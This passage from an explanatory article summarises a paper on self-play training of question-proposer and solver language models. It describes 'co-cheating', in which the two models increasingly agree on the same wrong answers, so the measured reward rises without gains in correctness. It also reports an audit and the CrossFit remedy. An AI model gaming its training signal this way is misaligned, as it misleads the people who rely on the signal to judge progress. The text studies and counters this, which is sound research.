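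Chen and colleagues call the result co-cheating. The two models increasingly agree on errors, so the training signal rises without a matching rise in correctness. This can happen without intent from either model. It differs from the failures of the number games, where one side's win is the other's loss, because both models can gain from a shared mistake.

### Checking the agreement against the documents

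To detect co-cheating, Chen and colleagues saved every source document, label and set of five responses used for the proposer's reward. After training, GPT-6 Astra worked out a reference answer from each document and judged the label and responses against it. Its verdicts did not affect training, so neither model could adapt to them.

The audit produces four rates over all pairs of a label and a response. $A$ is the share that match, and $T_S$ is the share in which the solver's response is correct. False agreement, $F$, is the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Lost credit, $L$, is the share in which the solver is right but the label is wrong. These definitions imply that

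$$A = T_S + F - L,$$

because matches consist of correct responses, minus those that a wrong label denied credit, plus the shared errors. The training loop can measure only $A$. When $F$ grows and $L$ shrinks, $A$ rises even if the solver has not improved.

Training ran for three rounds on Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion weights. Between the first and third rounds, average false agreement rose from 0.4% to 6.1% for the 4B model and from 0.3% to 8.8% for the 9B model. In the 9B model's third round, measured agreement was 75.2%, but only 68.9% of the solver's responses were correct, and about one match in nine was a shared error.

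Harder questions could explain a fall in correctness, but not growing agreement on the same wrong answers. Training still raised the average score on a separate set of 1,325 questions from seven search benchmarks, from 38.4% to 40.0% for the 4B model and from 40.9% to 42.8% for the 9B model.

The auditor is another language model, and *False Frontiers* reports no human check of its verdicts. The auditor also left about 14% of the cases unresolved. However, it had the source document, which the solver lacked, and it had not been trained on the loop's labels.

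### Why asking the same model again does little

The obvious remedy is to check each label before training on it. In Chen and colleagues' version, the same model answers every question three times with the document and three times without it, and never sees the proposer's draft answer. The system keeps a question only if at least two of the three answers in each set match and the two majority answers agree. It then uses that shared answer as the training label.

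This reduced false agreement only from 6.1% to 5.7% for the 4B model and from 8.8% to 7.2% for the 9B model. Label accuracy for the 4B model stayed at 74.7%. The benchmark averages rose by 0.7 and 0.8 points, less than the sampling error, while reserved computing time rose by about 90%.

A small calculation shows why repetition is such a weak check. Suppose the model gives one particular wrong answer with probability $p$ each time, with or without the document, and is otherwise right. The chance that the wrong answer wins both majorities is

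$$\left[p^2(3-2p)\right]^2.$$

This is about 1% for an occasional slip ($p = 0.2$) and about 80% for a habitual error ($p = 0.8$). Checking removes most of the slips but lets through most of the habitual errors, which then look verified. Like Double Ratchet's detectors that never flag anything, the six answers can agree with each other without providing any information about the truth.

Any wrong label that passes the check also still affects the reward used to train the solver, which may then repeat the error when it scores another question from the same document.

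### Separating what the two sides learned from

CrossFit, the main method in *False Frontiers*, closes that route. It splits the source documents in half and trains a separate extra solver on questions from each half. Each extra solver then scores the proposer's questions from the half it was not trained on. The main solver still trains on all the questions, and the reward formula stays the same.

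In the bridge example, the solver that scores the new question has never trained on a label from the bridge document, so it has no particular reason to answer 1924. Probably none of its answers will match the wrong label, and the proposer will get no reward.

The idea comes from cross-fitting, a statistical method that predicts each part of a dataset with a model fitted to the other parts. Chen and colleagues use the same principle, but its mathematical guarantees don't apply because their proposer keeps changing the data.

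To find out which part of the design mattered, they gave the same 3,000 saved questions and labels to solvers with different training histories. Since the questions were identical, easier or better ones could not explain the differences. These are the rates of false agreement:

| Solver that scores the questions | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| The main solver, as in Dr. Zero | 5.8% | 7.3% |
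| A separate solver trained on the same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| A separate solver trained on all the data | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| A solver trained on the other half of the questions, split at random | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| A solver trained on the other half of the documents | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A separate solver is no better if it has learned from the same labels. Splitting the questions at random helps only a little, because two questions about the bridge can fall into different halves, and the solver can learn an error from one that is rewarded on the other. False agreement nearly disappears only when all the questions from a document are in the same half. Halving the extra training gave almost the same result (0.5% and 0.2%), so the benefit doesn't come from more training.

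Agreement is evidence of correctness only if the two sides are unlikely to make the same mistake. Asking one model six times does not remove the cause of the mistake, while CrossFit removes one important cause, learning from the same wrong label.

### What CrossFit improved

When Chen and colleagues reran the whole training process, the third round gave these results:

| Model and method | Labels correct | Agreement | False agreement | Benchmark average |
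|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, Dr. Zero | 74.7% | 71.0% | 6.1% | 40.0% |
| 4B, repeated checking | 74.7% | 74.5% | 5.7% | 40.7% |
| 4B, CrossFit | 81.9% | 67.9% | 3.0% | 48.8% |
| 9B, Dr. Zero | 73.7% | 75.2% | 8.8% | 42.8% |
| 9B, repeated checking | 77.0% | 78.8% | 7.2% | 43.6% |
| 9B, CrossFit | 85.1% | 70.9% | 3.7% | 51.2% |

CrossFit has the lowest agreement and the best benchmark scores, so a team that compared methods only by the training signal would have chosen the wrong one. The gains of 8.8 and 8.4 points are several times the sampling error, and both models improved on all seven benchmarks. CrossFit also beat Search-R1, which trains on externally supplied questions, by 8.7 and 7.8 points.

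The timing of CrossFit's lead supports the explanation. CrossFit and Dr. Zero share a first round, because the extra solvers only start scoring in the second. CrossFit led by just over four points after the second round and by more than eight after the third.

The fall in false agreement may not have caused the whole gain. Combining CrossFit with repeated checking reduced false agreement further, to 2.0% and 1.7%, but added only 0.3 points to the benchmark averages. Perhaps the extra solvers also gave the proposer a better measure of which questions were difficult. *False Frontiers* doesn't separate that effect from the fall in false agreement, and it reports no repeated runs of the full training.

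The extra solvers increased the reserved computing time by 72% for the 4B model and 79% for the 9B model. The version with half the extra training would add 36% to 40%.

### Why some false agreement remains

False agreement was 3.0% and 3.7% in the full runs, far above the 0.4% and 0.1% on the saved questions. One plausible reason is that the proposer adapts to the new scoring solvers. It earns rewards from them in a full run, so training can steer it towards errors that those solvers share.

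Both solvers still start from the same language model, so they share any misconceptions it acquired before this training. They also learn from the same proposer. If the proposer often confuses the start of construction with the opening date, each solver may learn that mistake from its own half of the documents and repeat it on the other half.

The documents may overlap as well. An encyclopedia article about the bridge could fall into one half and a news story based on it into the other. If the proposer makes the same mistake with both, each solver will separately learn the wrong date and then confirm it for the other half. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest keeping connected sources, such as the article and the news story, in the same half.
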